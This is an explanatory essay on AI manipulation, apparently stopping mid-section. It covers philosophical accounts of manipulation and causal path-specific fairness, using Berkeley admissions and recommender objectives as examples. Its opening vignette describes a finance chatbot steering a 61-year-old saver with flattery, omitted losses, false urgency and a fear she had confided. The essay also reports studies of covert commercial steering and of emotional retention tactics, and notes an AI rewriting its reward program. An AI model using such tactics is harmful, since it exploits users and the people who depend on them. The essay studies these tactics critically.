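# Who decides which channels of AI influence on people are legitimate

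## What counts as a channel of influence, and why people disagree about it

A chatbot is a computer program that holds conversations in ordinary language. People ask chatbots for facts, for help with work and for advice about health, money and politics, and the answers change what those people believe, want, feel and do. Much of this influence is welcome, since people usually ask for advice because they want to use it. But a chatbot can change someone's mind with a good argument, with flattery, or with a well-timed reminder of something the person once confided. Companies, users and the people around them often disagree about which of these means are acceptable and who gets to decide. Philosophers debated many of the same questions about advertising, medicine and politics before chatbots existed, without resolving them.

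### A conversation about savings

Suppose Ruth, who is 61, keeps £40,000 in a low-risk fund with an online investment company. She has mostly decided to leave it there, but one evening she asks the company's chatbot about a riskier fund on the same site. The chatbot says it is good to see her back. It points out that she will not need the money for six years, and that over periods that long the riskier fund has usually beaten inflation while the safe one has not. It gives the riskier fund's average yearly return but leaves out the year the fund lost a third of its value. It tells her that her questions are sharper than most customers'. It mentions that a reduced fee ends at midnight, which is true, although the company runs the same offer every month. Three weeks earlier, while getting help with a pension form, Ruth had mentioned that her father ran out of money before he died. The chatbot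 now brings this up and says that growth protects people from running out of money. Ruth moves her savings to the riskier fund.

Ruth noticed the compliment and rather liked it. Nothing she read was false. The company trained the chatbot to raise the share of conversations that end in a transfer, but nobody there told it to flatter or frighten anyone. Ruth's husband, who expects to live on the same savings, hears about it at the weekend.

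At least six things influenced Ruth: reasons, selective facts, warmth, praise, urgency and something she had confided earlier. Using what she had confided is a form of personalization, which means fitting output to the information a system has about a person. If the praise went beyond what her questions deserved, it was an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user more than the facts warrant.

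*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India. In the finance studies, participants split a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one, talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to promote one of the funds, and then split the money again. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead. The people who talked with the model moved towards its side more often than the card readers did, and more of them staked a small bonus on the result.

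### Influence, persuasion, coercion, manipulation

Influence is a broad, neutral word. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (Cardiff University, 2024) gives the example of a passenger who influences a driver by warning of an obstacle, which nobody minds. A channel of influence is one route by which an AI system's output changes a person's beliefs, wants, feelings or actions. In graphs of causes and effects, the formal counterpart of a channel is a path, which is a chain of arrows. Researchers call the part of an effect that travels along chosen paths a path-specific effect.

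A channel is admissible to a decider who has classed it as acceptable. It is legitimate when there is a justification for using it that holds for the people it affects, regardless of who classed it as acceptable. The investment company can make flattery admissible by writing a rule that permits it, but that doesn't settle whether flattery is legitimate.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe rational persuasion as offering someone reasons they can evaluate. Coercion means narrowing someone's options until only one rational choice remains, as a robber does with a gun. They describe manipulation as influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people think is wrong.

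Many kinds of influence fall between argument and force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) opens with Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya by giving reasons. It lists ten things he might try next, including charm, guilt, nagging, exaggeration, threatening to sulk and working on her fears. All of these look manipulative, at least under some descriptions. Wearing a suit to a job interview is also neither argument nor force, yet hardly anyone objects to it, which raises the question of what makes Irving's tactics different.

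### Five answers

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Hiddenness matters on this view because people can allow for influence they can see, as shoppers do with a salesman's compliments.

A teenager nagging for a new phone is an awkward case for the view that manipulation must be hidden. The parents know what the teenager is doing, yet people ordinarily call nagging manipulation, as they do guilt trips and peer pressure. Susser and colleagues reply that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at covert manipulation. That may be true of clumsy flattery, but it doesn't explain the teenager's nagging well, because the teenager never tried to hide anything.

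Another view is that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. Taken literally, this covers very little beyond subliminal messages and hypnosis, if those work as films portray them. It excludes all of Irving's tactics, because Tonya keeps deliberating under each of them. But if any non-rational influence counts, the view covers far too much. Graphic smoking warnings, for example, often influence people without telling them anything new, and they are not obviously manipulative. The philosopher Massimo Renzo takes a middle position, that manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to the reasons they have. But there are many kinds of reasons, including moral reasons, self-interested reasons, reasons the person accepts, and reasons that apply whether or not the person accepts them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this family of views is hard to assess until its defenders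 specify which kind they mean.

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A manipulator might induce a false belief, guilt that the facts do not warrant, or a fixation on something that hardly matters to the choice. This explains Iago's manipulation of Othello very well but has trouble with emotional blackmail. Suppose Irving threatens to sulk for a month unless his friend Tonya drops her plan, and he means it. If she gives in, she has made no error about him. In his 2025 version, the Mistake Account, Noggle places the error in the choice instead, arguing that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement. That may be right, but if Tonya values the friendship more than her plan, she has not obviously acted against her better judgement.

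In Joel Rudinow's 1978 account, a manipulator uses deception or plays on a supposed weakness of the target. Some recent computer science definitions are similar; *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make judgements. Using a person's weakness or dependence for someone else's gain is called exploitation. Rudinow himself gave a difficult case for this view of manipulation. A man fakes a suicide attempt so that a police officer will bring him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist sees through him, but hospital rules oblige her to admit him at the officer's request. He seems to have manipulated her without fooling her or exploiting any weakness in how she thinks.

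In *(Online) Manipulation*, Michael Klenk starts from cases of open manipulation and argues that manipulation is sometimes hidden but always careless. On his account, the manipulator chooses a means of influence without regard to whether it shows the other person any reason to do what the manipulator wants. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk replaced "carelessness" with "indifference" because the first word made readers think of lazy people rather than schemers. The account covers nagging, charm and hidden tricks. Unfortunately, it also seems to cover wearing a good suit to a job interview, since the candidate chooses the suit for its effect, knowing that it is almost no evidence of how anyone behaves at work.

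Some philosophers have stopped looking for a definition of manipulation. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen both think the word covers a loose cluster of features, none of them present in every case. For practical purposes, Anne Barnhill suggests finding the feature of an influence that provoked the complaint and asking whether that feature is a problem. Looking at one channel of influence at a time roughly follows her advice.

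Calling something manipulation does not settle whether it was wrong, either. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but begins to waver, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Plenty of people would agree that he manipulated her and still think he did the right thing, while wishing he had found another way.

### Ruth's conversation under each account

| Account | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
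|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Leaving out the bad year; the reason her father came up, which she could not easily discover | Compliment, warmth and deadline, all in plain view |
| Getting round reason (loose reading) | Warmth, compliment, the reminder of her father | The argument about six years |
| Faulty mental states | Leaving out the bad year, if she now underrates the risk; the deadline, if she thinks the offer will not return | The compliment, if her questions really were sharp |
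| Exploited weakness | The reminder of her father | The argument about six years |
| Indifference | Everything, including the argument about six years | Nothing |

The bottom row is surprising because the argument about six years is a good one, and on the other accounts it is the part of the conversation that isn't manipulative. But the chatbot produced it for the same reason it produced the compliment: sentences like it had led to transfers during training. A defender of the indifference account can accept this result, but it means that a system trained this way would manipulate people even when it told them only what they needed to hear.

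Noggle's test gives no clear answer about Ruth's father. Fear of running out of money is reasonable at 61. The chatbot may have got her to dwell on it too much, but sensible people will disagree about how much is too much.

Susser and colleagues require the influence to be intentional, but nobody intended this influence, or at least not the parts that look bad. If their requirement is applied strictly, the top row may be empty.

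### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines cases in which a system influences people in ways its designers did not plan. It sorts the possible notions of manipulation along four axes.

A system has an incentive to change people when doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Carroll and colleagues make this precise with causal influence diagrams, which have separate kinds of nodes for the system's decisions, facts about the world, and whatever the training maximizes. The system has an incentive to control a fact if a path runs from its decision, through that fact, to the reward. In Ruth's case, the path runs from the chatbot's words through her state of mind to the transfer. Her state of mind is the mediator, the variable between cause and effect. Knowing about incentives is useful because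 designers can sometimes remove them. But an incentive proves little by itself, because a system may never learn to act on it, and a system with no incentive may still pick up manipulative habits by imitating the novels and web pages in its training data.

Intent is harder. Carroll and colleagues count a system as intending a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Under one formal test they cite, a system intends an action if it performed the action, had alternatives, and the action was at least as good as those alternatives according to the system's own picture of the world and measure of value. We can ask a person what they believe and value, or infer it from our experience with people. But a language model's picture of the world is implicit in its billions of numerical settings, and there is no agreed way to read it. Yet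 if we drop intent altogether, a system that did something covert and harmful once, while trying out actions at random, would count as a manipulator.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with a simpler machine, an algorithm that tries many versions of a web page and keeps whichever sells most. It may well settle on a design that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. One can say that manipulation does not require intent, that the algorithm does not manipulate, or that it does so only in a loose sense. One can also ask whether the company that designed the system took enough care to keep it from using such methods. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) leaves open how to evaluate influence that no human intention explains. Cardiff University's post suggests asking whether the influence was an accident, and explaining it by what the system optimizes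 for. This seems the most workable approach to Ruth's case. The company did not plan the remark about her father, but it set up a process that kept whatever moved money, so the remark was hardly an accident.

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They call an influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't agree. That definition of coercion is a stretch, because it would cover parents worn down by nagging, who had other options. It is also unclear what has to be hidden. Ruth knew that she was talking to a machine and that the company owned it, but not what the company had trained it to do. Asking people afterwards whether they noticed an influence is unreliable, because the question itself can prompt them to say yes.

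Judging whether an influence is harmful requires a baseline to compare it with. The person's starting point is a poor baseline because it counts every significant change as harm, and people often change for the better. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate how people would have changed without the system, but that depends on what they would have done instead. Ruth might have talked to nobody, to a cautious friend, or to a salesman on commission, and the chatbot looks better or worse depending on which of these it replaced.

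A related proposal marks off part of the world as a "delicate state" and gives the system no incentive to change it. A delicate state, such as a user's preferences or moods, is hard to write a goal for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Somebody has to decide what it includes, and Carroll and colleagues point out that these technical choices involve value judgements that are easy to miss. Designers cannot avoid such judgements by ruling out all intentional influence, because a program that teaches mathematics would be useless if it didn't change its students' beliefs.

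### Designer, user and affected party

Three parties have a stake in a case like Ruth's. The designer is the company, or the people in it, that builds, trains or configures the system. The user is the person who talks to it. An affected party is anyone else the influence reaches, such as a relative, the members of a forum or fellow voters.

The designer knows the training target and can see averages over many thousands of conversations. It earns its fee when the money moves, whether or not the move was wise. It can also learn which channels draw complaints. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) studied how companion apps reply when users say goodbye. Emotional appeals could keep people talking for longer. Blunt or needy appeals were more likely to provoke a backlash, while quieter ones, such as hints that the user was about to miss something, could prolong use without being noticed.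 A company that tracks only usage and complaints would therefore come to favour channels that its customers don't notice.

Ruth knows how much she can afford to lose and what her father's last years mean to her, which the company does not, but she knows very little about the company's side. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested 2,012 shoppers with five leading models, and the models steered people towards sponsored products largely without their noticing. Moving the sponsored products from a search page into a chat had a comparatively small effect. Having the model actively try to persuade people had an effect roughly ten times larger, and labels modelled on existing advertising rules did not make this visible enough. Users also supply some of the information that can be used to persuade them. *The Ethics of Generative AI* points out that people may confide more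 readily in a system that appears sympathetic and patient.

Ruth's husband knows nothing until the weekend. He has about as much at stake as she does, but he had no chance to resist the influence or agree to it.

### Three disagreements

If the three of them argued about it on Monday, they could be arguing about quite different things.

They might disagree about what the influence did, for example whether the remark about Ruth's father moved her or the argument alone would have been enough. Akbulut and colleagues studied such effects in conversations about public policy, looking for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. When the model had instructions to use such cues, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions changed people's minds and actions about equally often.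 Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while maligning other groups and sowing doubt about the person's surroundings were associated with more. These correlations were not corrected for the number of comparisons and do not show that frightening people backfires, but they do count against assuming that the most unpleasant channel is the most powerful one. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that their larger claim, that manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy, also needs to be tested. More data should narrow disagreements of this kind.

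Data will not narrow a disagreement about which test applies. Suppose an experiment showed that the remark about her father made no difference. The company would say that the remark did no harm, and Ruth might answer that the chatbot should not have used it anyway. Akbulut and colleagues would say that the company is talking about outcome harm, which depends on a bad result, and Ruth about process harm, which is present in any attempt to subvert someone's reasoning, even one that fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, states that researchers still disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence. It adds that anyone who wants to monitor a chatbot for manipulative output must first define manipulation, and that restrictions that limit the harm will probably also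 limit useful teaching, emotional support and commerce.

They might also agree on a test but disagree about who is entitled to apply it. Carroll and colleagues suggest consulting users, for example by asking beforehand how much time they would like to spend on a service next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they changed. Approval given on reflection is endorsement, but a conversation that changed Ruth's mind about the fund may also have affected what she thinks of the conversation. The company could apply the test instead, but its interests conflict directly with some of what its users want for themselves, as Carroll and colleagues note of online platforms. Consulting users also leaves out Ruth's husband, who never used the chatbot but has half his retirement savings in the fund.

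## Berkeley admissions: one causal path judged both fair and unfair

Researchers who study discrimination have argued for fifty years over a case much like Ruth's. In the autumn of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and about 35% of the 4,321 women who applied for graduate study. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large. In 1975, the statistician Peter Bickel, with Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell, published a study of whether the university was discriminating against women.

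Each department at Berkeley chose its own students, so the obvious next step was to look for the departments that favoured men. These are the figures for the six largest:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 60% | 68% | 520 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
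| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |

Together, these departments admitted 43.7% of the men and 30.3% of the women. But four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men, and the other two favoured men by only three or four points. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, happened because men and women tended to apply to different departments. Half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. The other four departments rejected most applicants of either sex.

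### Two paths from sex to admission

A causal graph of the case needs only three variables, and two paths run through it:

- sex → admission
- sex → department choice → admission

The direct path covers anything a committee does differently because an applicant is a woman. The indirect path runs through a mediator, department choice. Sex affects which departments people apply to, and that affects their chances of admission.

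The 13.3-point gap in the six departments lumps both paths together. Path-specific effects are a way of pulling them apart. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, describe the procedure, which for the direct path at Berkeley goes like this:

1. Pick a baseline value for the attribute, here "woman".
2. Pick the paths to measure, here only the direct one.
3. Switch the attribute to its other value along those paths and leave it at the baseline everywhere else. The committees now treat each woman as they would treat a man, but she still applies to the department she would have chosen as a woman.
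4. Take the admission rate in this imagined world and subtract the rate in the world where the attribute keeps its baseline value on every path.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl imagined the third step as an experiment in which women apply to the departments they prefer but tick "male" on the form. The procedure also works in larger graphs. Designers can write a path-specific effect into a system's training objective so that the system ignores one channel.

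Nobody can observe the imagined world. But if no hidden factor affects both department choice and admission, the ordinary admission rates are enough to calculate what would happen in it. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, use a formula of Pearl's for this. With women as the baseline, it comes to

$$\text{direct effect}=\sum_{d}\bigl[P(\text{admitted}\mid \text{man},d)-P(\text{admitted}\mid \text{woman},d)\bigr]\times P(d\mid \text{woman})$$

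where *d* runs over the departments. In words: for each department, take the men's admission rate minus the women's, multiply by the share of women who applied there, and add up the results.

In the table above, the women's actual admission rate is 30.33%. If they had applied to the same departments but been admitted at the men's rates, it would have been 30.28%. The direct effect is therefore about −0.05 percentage points, or one fewer admission among the 1,835 women who applied. Department choice accounts for practically the whole gap between the men's and women's rates.

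That number is tiny partly by coincidence. If they had admitted women at the same rates as men, departments A, B, D and F would have admitted about 35 fewer women, and C and E about 34 more. Bhadane and colleagues warn that because the formula averages over departments, a bias against women in one can cancel a bias against men in another.

The choice of baseline matters too. Chiappa and Gillam take men as the baseline, so they weight the departments by where men applied. Applying women's admission rates to men's department choices gives 51.2%, compared with men's actual 43.7%. The direct effect is now 7.6 points in favour of women, and department choice lowers their rate by 20.9 points. The results change mainly because department A's 82% admission rate for women now counts for 825 applicants instead of 108. Both calculations add up to the same overall gap, and the direct path doesn't explain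 women's lower admission rate in either of them.

The same table can give two different figures for how unfair Berkeley was to women. With women as the baseline, the figure is about zero if only the direct path is unfair, and about 13 points if the path through department choice is unfair as well.

### Who judged the path, and why

Bickel and his colleagues found no pattern of discrimination by the admissions committees. But they wrote that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" towards fields that were more crowded and less well funded, with poorer job prospects. So on their account, something had gone wrong on the path through department choice before the applications reached Berkeley.

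Chiappa and Gillam go further. They write that the effect of gender through department choice "is not unfair" because women applied more often to departments with lower admission rates. That describes the path but doesn't explain why anyone should accept it. However, Berkeley is only an illustration in a paper about method, and they needed an example of a harmless path. The assumption that only the direct path is unfair is also common, according to Bhadane and colleagues, who refer readers to a critique of it.

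Critics argue that the departments themselves may have influenced where women applied. A department might have advertised its programme in a way that put women off, had a reputation for treating them badly, or paid its female graduate students less than its male ones. Any of these would have led women to apply elsewhere, and the admissions table would look the same as if they had preferred other subjects. Classing the path through department choice as fair therefore assumes that nothing like this happened on a significant scale.

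Some kinds of unfairness don't fit into the graph. If the university had steadily cut the budgets of programmes that women liked, leaving those programmes with fewer places, the graph couldn't include that policy. Its variables describe applicants, and a funding policy isn't a property of an applicant.

Part of the disagreement is about whose conduct is being judged. Treating every application alike is a good defence for an admissions committee accused of discrimination. It is a much weaker defence for the university, which decides how many places each department has, and it doesn't show whether the schools and families that shaped the applicants' interests did so fairly.

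American courts have considered a case with the same causal structure. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, argued before the Supreme Court in 1970, a power company had begun requiring a high school diploma for some of its better-paid jobs. Fewer Black people in the area had diplomas, so the requirement put them at a disadvantage, even though the company could say that it was judging people by education and not by race. The court held that "business necessity" did not justify the requirement. Under that principle, an employer may use a criterion that disadvantages a group if the business needs it. Education lay on the causal path from race to the job, just as department choice lay on the path from sex to admission at Berkeley, and the court counted the path through education as discrimination.

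### What better data could settle

Some of the Berkeley dispute is about facts. Soon after the 1975 paper appeared, the statistician William Kruskal objected that a hidden factor, such as an applicant's home state, might affect both where people apply and whether they get in. If so, comparing men and women within a department can mislead.

A made-up example shows how. Suppose a department prefers applicants from within the state, and also marks women down:

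| | In-state | Out-of-state | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men admitted | 60% | 40% | 45% |
| Women admitted | 50% | 30% | 45% |

A woman's chance of admission is ten percentage points lower than that of a man from the same place. But if three quarters of the women who apply are in-state, and only a quarter of the men, the overall admission rates are identical. Anyone who looked only at the department's totals would conclude that it treated men and women equally.

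Bhadane and colleagues tested whether the Berkeley figures could reveal a direct effect once we admit that such hidden factors may exist. Suppose that sex affects admission only through department choice. Then, whatever the hidden factor is, the data have to satisfy an inequality for every department *d*:

$$\max_{s}P(d,\text{admitted}\mid s)+\max_{s}P(d,\text{rejected}\mid s)\le 1$$

The first term is the share of all male applicants who applied to the department and got in, or the same share for women, whichever is larger. The second term does the same for rejections. If the two terms add up to more than one for any department, there must be a direct effect. Bhadane and colleagues found no violation in a million random draws from the range of probabilities consistent with the Berkeley data. They call fairness "undecidable" from these data, because an unfair process can also satisfy the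 inequality.

The totals in the Berkeley table are far too low for this test to establish a direct effect. The largest, for department C, is about 0.32. If every department had admitted all of its men and none of its women, the largest total would still have been only about 0.45, because applicants were spread over so many departments. The test would miss even the most blatant discrimination. To explain such a result without a direct effect, a hidden factor would have to line up with people's choices in an extremely unlikely way, but the test does not rule out unlikely explanations. Anyone willing to assume that hidden factors at Berkeley were modest can learn more from the table, but would have to defend that assumption.

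With records of applicants' home states and qualifications, researchers could check whether similar men and women were equally likely to be admitted to each department. Qualifications matter because women who applied to male-dominated departments may have been unusually strong candidates. If so, equal admission rates would be a sign of bias. Evidence about why women chose the departments they did, such as old prospectuses or interviews with people who decided not to apply, would help in judging whether the path through department choice was fair.

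There is also a conceptual problem that records would not solve. Switching someone's sex along the direct path is easy to picture because it only changes what the committee sees, but switching it along the path to department choice means imagining the same person with a different upbringing. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) reports a debate over whether questions like this have definite answers. Some researchers accept hypotheticals such as "if they had been white", while others accept only changes that someone could actually make, such as putting a different name on a CV. Nobody can test the disputed Berkeley path, the one through department choice, by changing a form.

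Now suppose the records showed that no department ever discouraged women, and that the whole pattern came from what girls heard at home and at school. Chiappa and Gillam's classification would look much better. But someone could still hold that a public university shouldn't pass on a disadvantage it knows about, and could propose adding places in the crowded fields. That person would accept the figures but disagree about what a university owes its applicants, and no further admissions data would change their mind.

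### Who fills in the list of unfair paths

A formal definition of fairness can be precise and still leave open which causal paths are unfair. Path-specific fairness, for example, requires that if a sensitive attribute such as race were different along the unfair paths, the rate of favourable decisions would stay the same among people who are alike in the chosen respects. Someone has to decide which paths are unfair, because the definition works with any list of them.

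In their catalogue of fairness definitions, Mitchell and colleagues describe the unfair paths as "user-specified". The user is the analyst who applies the method, not a person affected by the decision. A related definition relies on "resolving" variables, which a sensitive attribute influences "in a manner that we accept as nondiscriminatory". It is unclear who "we" refers to. Mitchell and colleagues do see an advantage in causal language, because it can make value judgements more explicit. The Berkeley case partly supports this. Two people who disagree about it can point to the same arrow in a causal diagram, which they couldn't do with only the admission rates of 44% and 35%.

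Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, have a regulator decide which influences are legitimate. In their example, the regulator must certify an AI system that a bank wants to use for loan decisions. The regulator lists the sensitive variables, such as gender and ethnicity. The bank can then ask for "allowed" variables, mainly salary in their example, which it may use even though they correlate with a sensitive one. The system passes if changing the sensitive variables makes no difference to the decision when the allowed ones are held fixed. This must hold for each applicant and not just on average, so a system with offsetting biases like those in the Berkeley table would not pass.

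To get a variable allowed, the bank has to show with data that using it is a business necessity. It might argue that without considering salaries, it would make such bad decisions that it would have to stop lending. In a less clear case that Chockler and Halpern borrow, a state government prefers to hire budget analysts from prestigious universities because such people have done best in the past, and the preference disadvantages African-American applicants. They think allowing university rank as a variable would require a strong business case. They also expect that groups who disagree with the regulator's choice might go to court, and say "ethicists and society at large may have to resolve" these questions.

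This division of labour is better than letting the bank judge itself, but it still favours the bank, because business necessity is about what the bank needs and the bank collects the evidence. Applicants might have a say if the regulator consults them. Otherwise, they have to sue.

Classifying variables also doesn't guarantee that a system will follow the classification. A bank's system might infer from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates, and so use religion without having a variable for it. Combinations of variables can be harder to spot. In Chockler and Halpern's example, pet ownership might reveal a good deal about gender, but only when combined with salary. So they would have the regulator check whether the disallowed inputs reveal sensitive information, alone or combined with the allowed ones.

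### The price of enforcing a rule about paths

Even when everyone agrees on the list, enforcing it can have odd results. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, imagine a college with limited places. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both applicants' preparation and their scores on an admissions test. The committee sees only race and the test score. It accepts that race affects admission through preparation, but it objects to the path that runs from race through opportunities straight to the test score, because that path may reflect coaching or cultural bias in the test. So it requires that, for applicants of a given race and score, the chance of admission would stay the same if their race were different along that path alone.

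The only policy that satisfies the rule is a lottery. If the applicant with the best chance of admission had been of a different race along the forbidden path, she might have had any of a range of scores. Under the rule, her actual chance must equal the average chance of applicants of the other race across all those scores. Nobody has a better chance than she does, so the average can equal hers only if every chance in it equals hers. Every applicant of the other race must therefore have the same chance as her. The rule ties everyone else's chance to an average over those same people, so all applicants have the same chance, whatever their test scores.

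The rule doesn't force a lottery in every case. If a change of race always moved the score by exactly the same number of points, the college could comply by setting a different cut-off for each group, though such a uniform shift seems unlikely in practice. Versions of the rule that compare people on fewer characteristics don't force a lottery either.

Those versions usually have a more general problem, however. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every possible population of applicants, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that every stakeholder in a broad class would prefer some other policy with the same limit on places. In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, the college could have had more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group by dropping the fairness rule. The proof also covers several other causal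 definitions of fairness, but not a weaker one that requires only that rejected applicants from each group would have been equally likely to graduate. Even that definition has the same problem in some common situations, including the college example.

How much this matters depends on which stakeholders are in the class. They can differ over how much they value diversity, but they have to agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group. These are fairly mild assumptions for a college. "Almost every" also has a technical meaning here, which is that exceptions exist but a population picked at random would practically never be one.

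A less visible assumption is that the stakeholders care only about who gets in. This excludes anyone who thinks it wrong for expensive coaching to decide a place, whatever the resulting class looks like. Akbulut and colleagues' distinction between process harm and outcome harm applies here as well. The theorem describes how a rule about paths worsens outcomes, and a person who objects to the process may find that tradeoff acceptable. But the theorem is a serious problem for anyone who defends such rules as a way to help disadvantaged groups, because in the example the rules leave the disadvantaged group with fewer places than it could have had.

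Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather have decision-makers aim directly for good outcomes and include the value of diversity in that goal. Decision-makers would then not need to sort paths into fair and unfair, but someone would still have to decide how much diversity is worth, and the researchers acknowledge that people's preferences are hard to find out.

### Writing the choice down

If the choice of paths is partly a value judgement and partly a guess about facts, an institution should at least keep a record of it. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues propose something similar in *Causal Humility* (October 2026). They worry that an uncertain causal finding tends to be stated with more certainty as it moves through an organisation. For example, an analyst reports finding no path from race to pay in one model fitted to one dataset, but the board is told that "race does not affect pay".

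They set four requirements. Analysts should disclose the assumptions and omissions that could change the conclusion. The claim should stay open to challenge as long as defensible models disagree. "Unresolved" should count as a proper result. The claim, and any action based on it, should be proportionate to the strength of the evidence. Action can still come before certainty, since uncertainty about a serious harm can be a reason for extra precaution.

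To put this into practice, Zanna and colleagues propose a "Causal Card", a form that travels with the finding. It has six fields:

- the decision and the exact claim about fairness
- the causal model or models behind the claim
- the assumptions and omissions that matter
- whether the finding survives under plausible alternatives
- its status, which can be stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved
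- what the institution did in response

They tried the card on a well-known dataset of American incomes, using three standard algorithms that infer causal graphs from data. One found a direct path from sex to salary and several indirect ones. Another kept the direct path from sex but found no path from race. The third could fully establish only a path from marital status. An auditor who ran only one algorithm could have reported different things about sex and race, depending on which they chose. The status on the card is "assumption-sensitive / unresolved".

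A card for Berkeley would have been useful because it would have listed "Department choice is a fair path" as an assumption, where a reader could dispute it, with Kruskal's home-state problem next to it. But Zanna and colleagues have not studied how auditors or affected people would use the cards, and they have no general rule for which alternative models are plausible enough to count. They also leave institutions to decide who has standing to challenge a causal account, so a company could fill in all six fields without consulting any outsiders.

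The same choice now comes up when language models write text. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) describes an analyst who needs made-up applicants to test an employment-support service. The analyst gives the model a person's sex and age and asks for a story that includes education, employment and salary. Without intervention, the model may reproduce stereotypes, and even if it copied real statistics perfectly, it would reproduce real disparities.

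The method starts from survey data and a causal diagram. The analyst chooses which effects of sex to remove, and can exempt some paths as business necessities. The software adjusts the data to match, draws the details of an imaginary person from it, and has the language model write a story around those details. In the example, the analyst removes the direct effects of sex on employment and salary but keeps any effect that runs through education.

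The method seems to work as intended. Okanović and colleagues tested four language models on three American surveys and one artificial population. When they removed every effect, the remaining gaps between groups were statistically indistinguishable from zero in all 20 comparisons. When they exempted education in the artificial population, part of the salary gap between men and women remained, as it should have. The method depends on representative data and a believable causal diagram, and it doesn't guarantee stories free of other stereotypes.

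The exempted path, from sex through education to salary, closely resembles the one at Berkeley. Women "shunted" into poorly funded fields would earn less through this path, which the analyst in the example has classed as acceptable. A reader of the finished stories would see women earning less than men but could not tell that somebody had chosen this. Okanović and colleagues say that such choices require expertise and consideration of the groups affected, but in the software one analyst makes them.

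## A recommender trained to ignore one channel

Regulators and analysts use lists of unfair paths to judge decisions or correct data. Designers can also build such a list into training, so that training doesn't reward the system for influencing people through a forbidden channel. The most developed proposal of this kind is for recommender systems, the programs that choose which articles, videos or products a website shows each visitor.

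Designers often train a recommender with a reward, a number that measures success, such as one point per click. Training strengthens whatever behavior brings in more reward. A recommender can get more clicks by learning what people like, or by making their tastes narrower and easier to predict. It can therefore start reshaping people's tastes without anyone planning it, much as Ruth's chatbot came to mention her father.

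*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing a recommender's incentive to change people's preferences. The recommender gets credit only for effects that do not pass through those preferences. Designers could instead penalize bad changes, but they would first have to write down which preferences are good.

The basic idea appeared a few years earlier in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016), which gave a formula for it and credited it to Chris Olah. In one of Taylor's examples, an AI's reward comes from a computer program. If the AI ignores any effect it has through that program, it gains nothing by rewriting the program to produce higher rewards. Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a general framework for long series of decisions and showed that several other safety proposals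 were special cases of it.

### Delicate, manipulable and stable

The framework divides the world around an agent (a system that chooses actions to earn reward) into a robust part and a delicate part. The delicate part consists of states such as preferences and moods, which are "subtle" (hard to write a goal for) and "manipulable" (easy to harm deliberately).

Political opinions are subtle because there may be no acceptable way to rank them, and even if there were, building a ranking into a machine might be wrong. The market price of a share is subtle because a trading program that earns reward by moving the price may be breaking the law. Sometimes designers could write the reward but prefer to keep roles separate, just as we ask judges to apply the law and ignore the political consequences.

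Neither condition covers accidental harm, so Farquhar and colleagues also require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that side effects of actions aimed at something else are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet.

Their method makes a system safe only if the delicate state is stable. They suggest that political beliefs might be stable, because most people can think critically and many sources influence them in different directions. This hypothesis seems less convincing for somebody who talks to the same chatbot every evening. One harmful side effect shows that a state is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove stability.

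### Scoring an action as if the person had not changed

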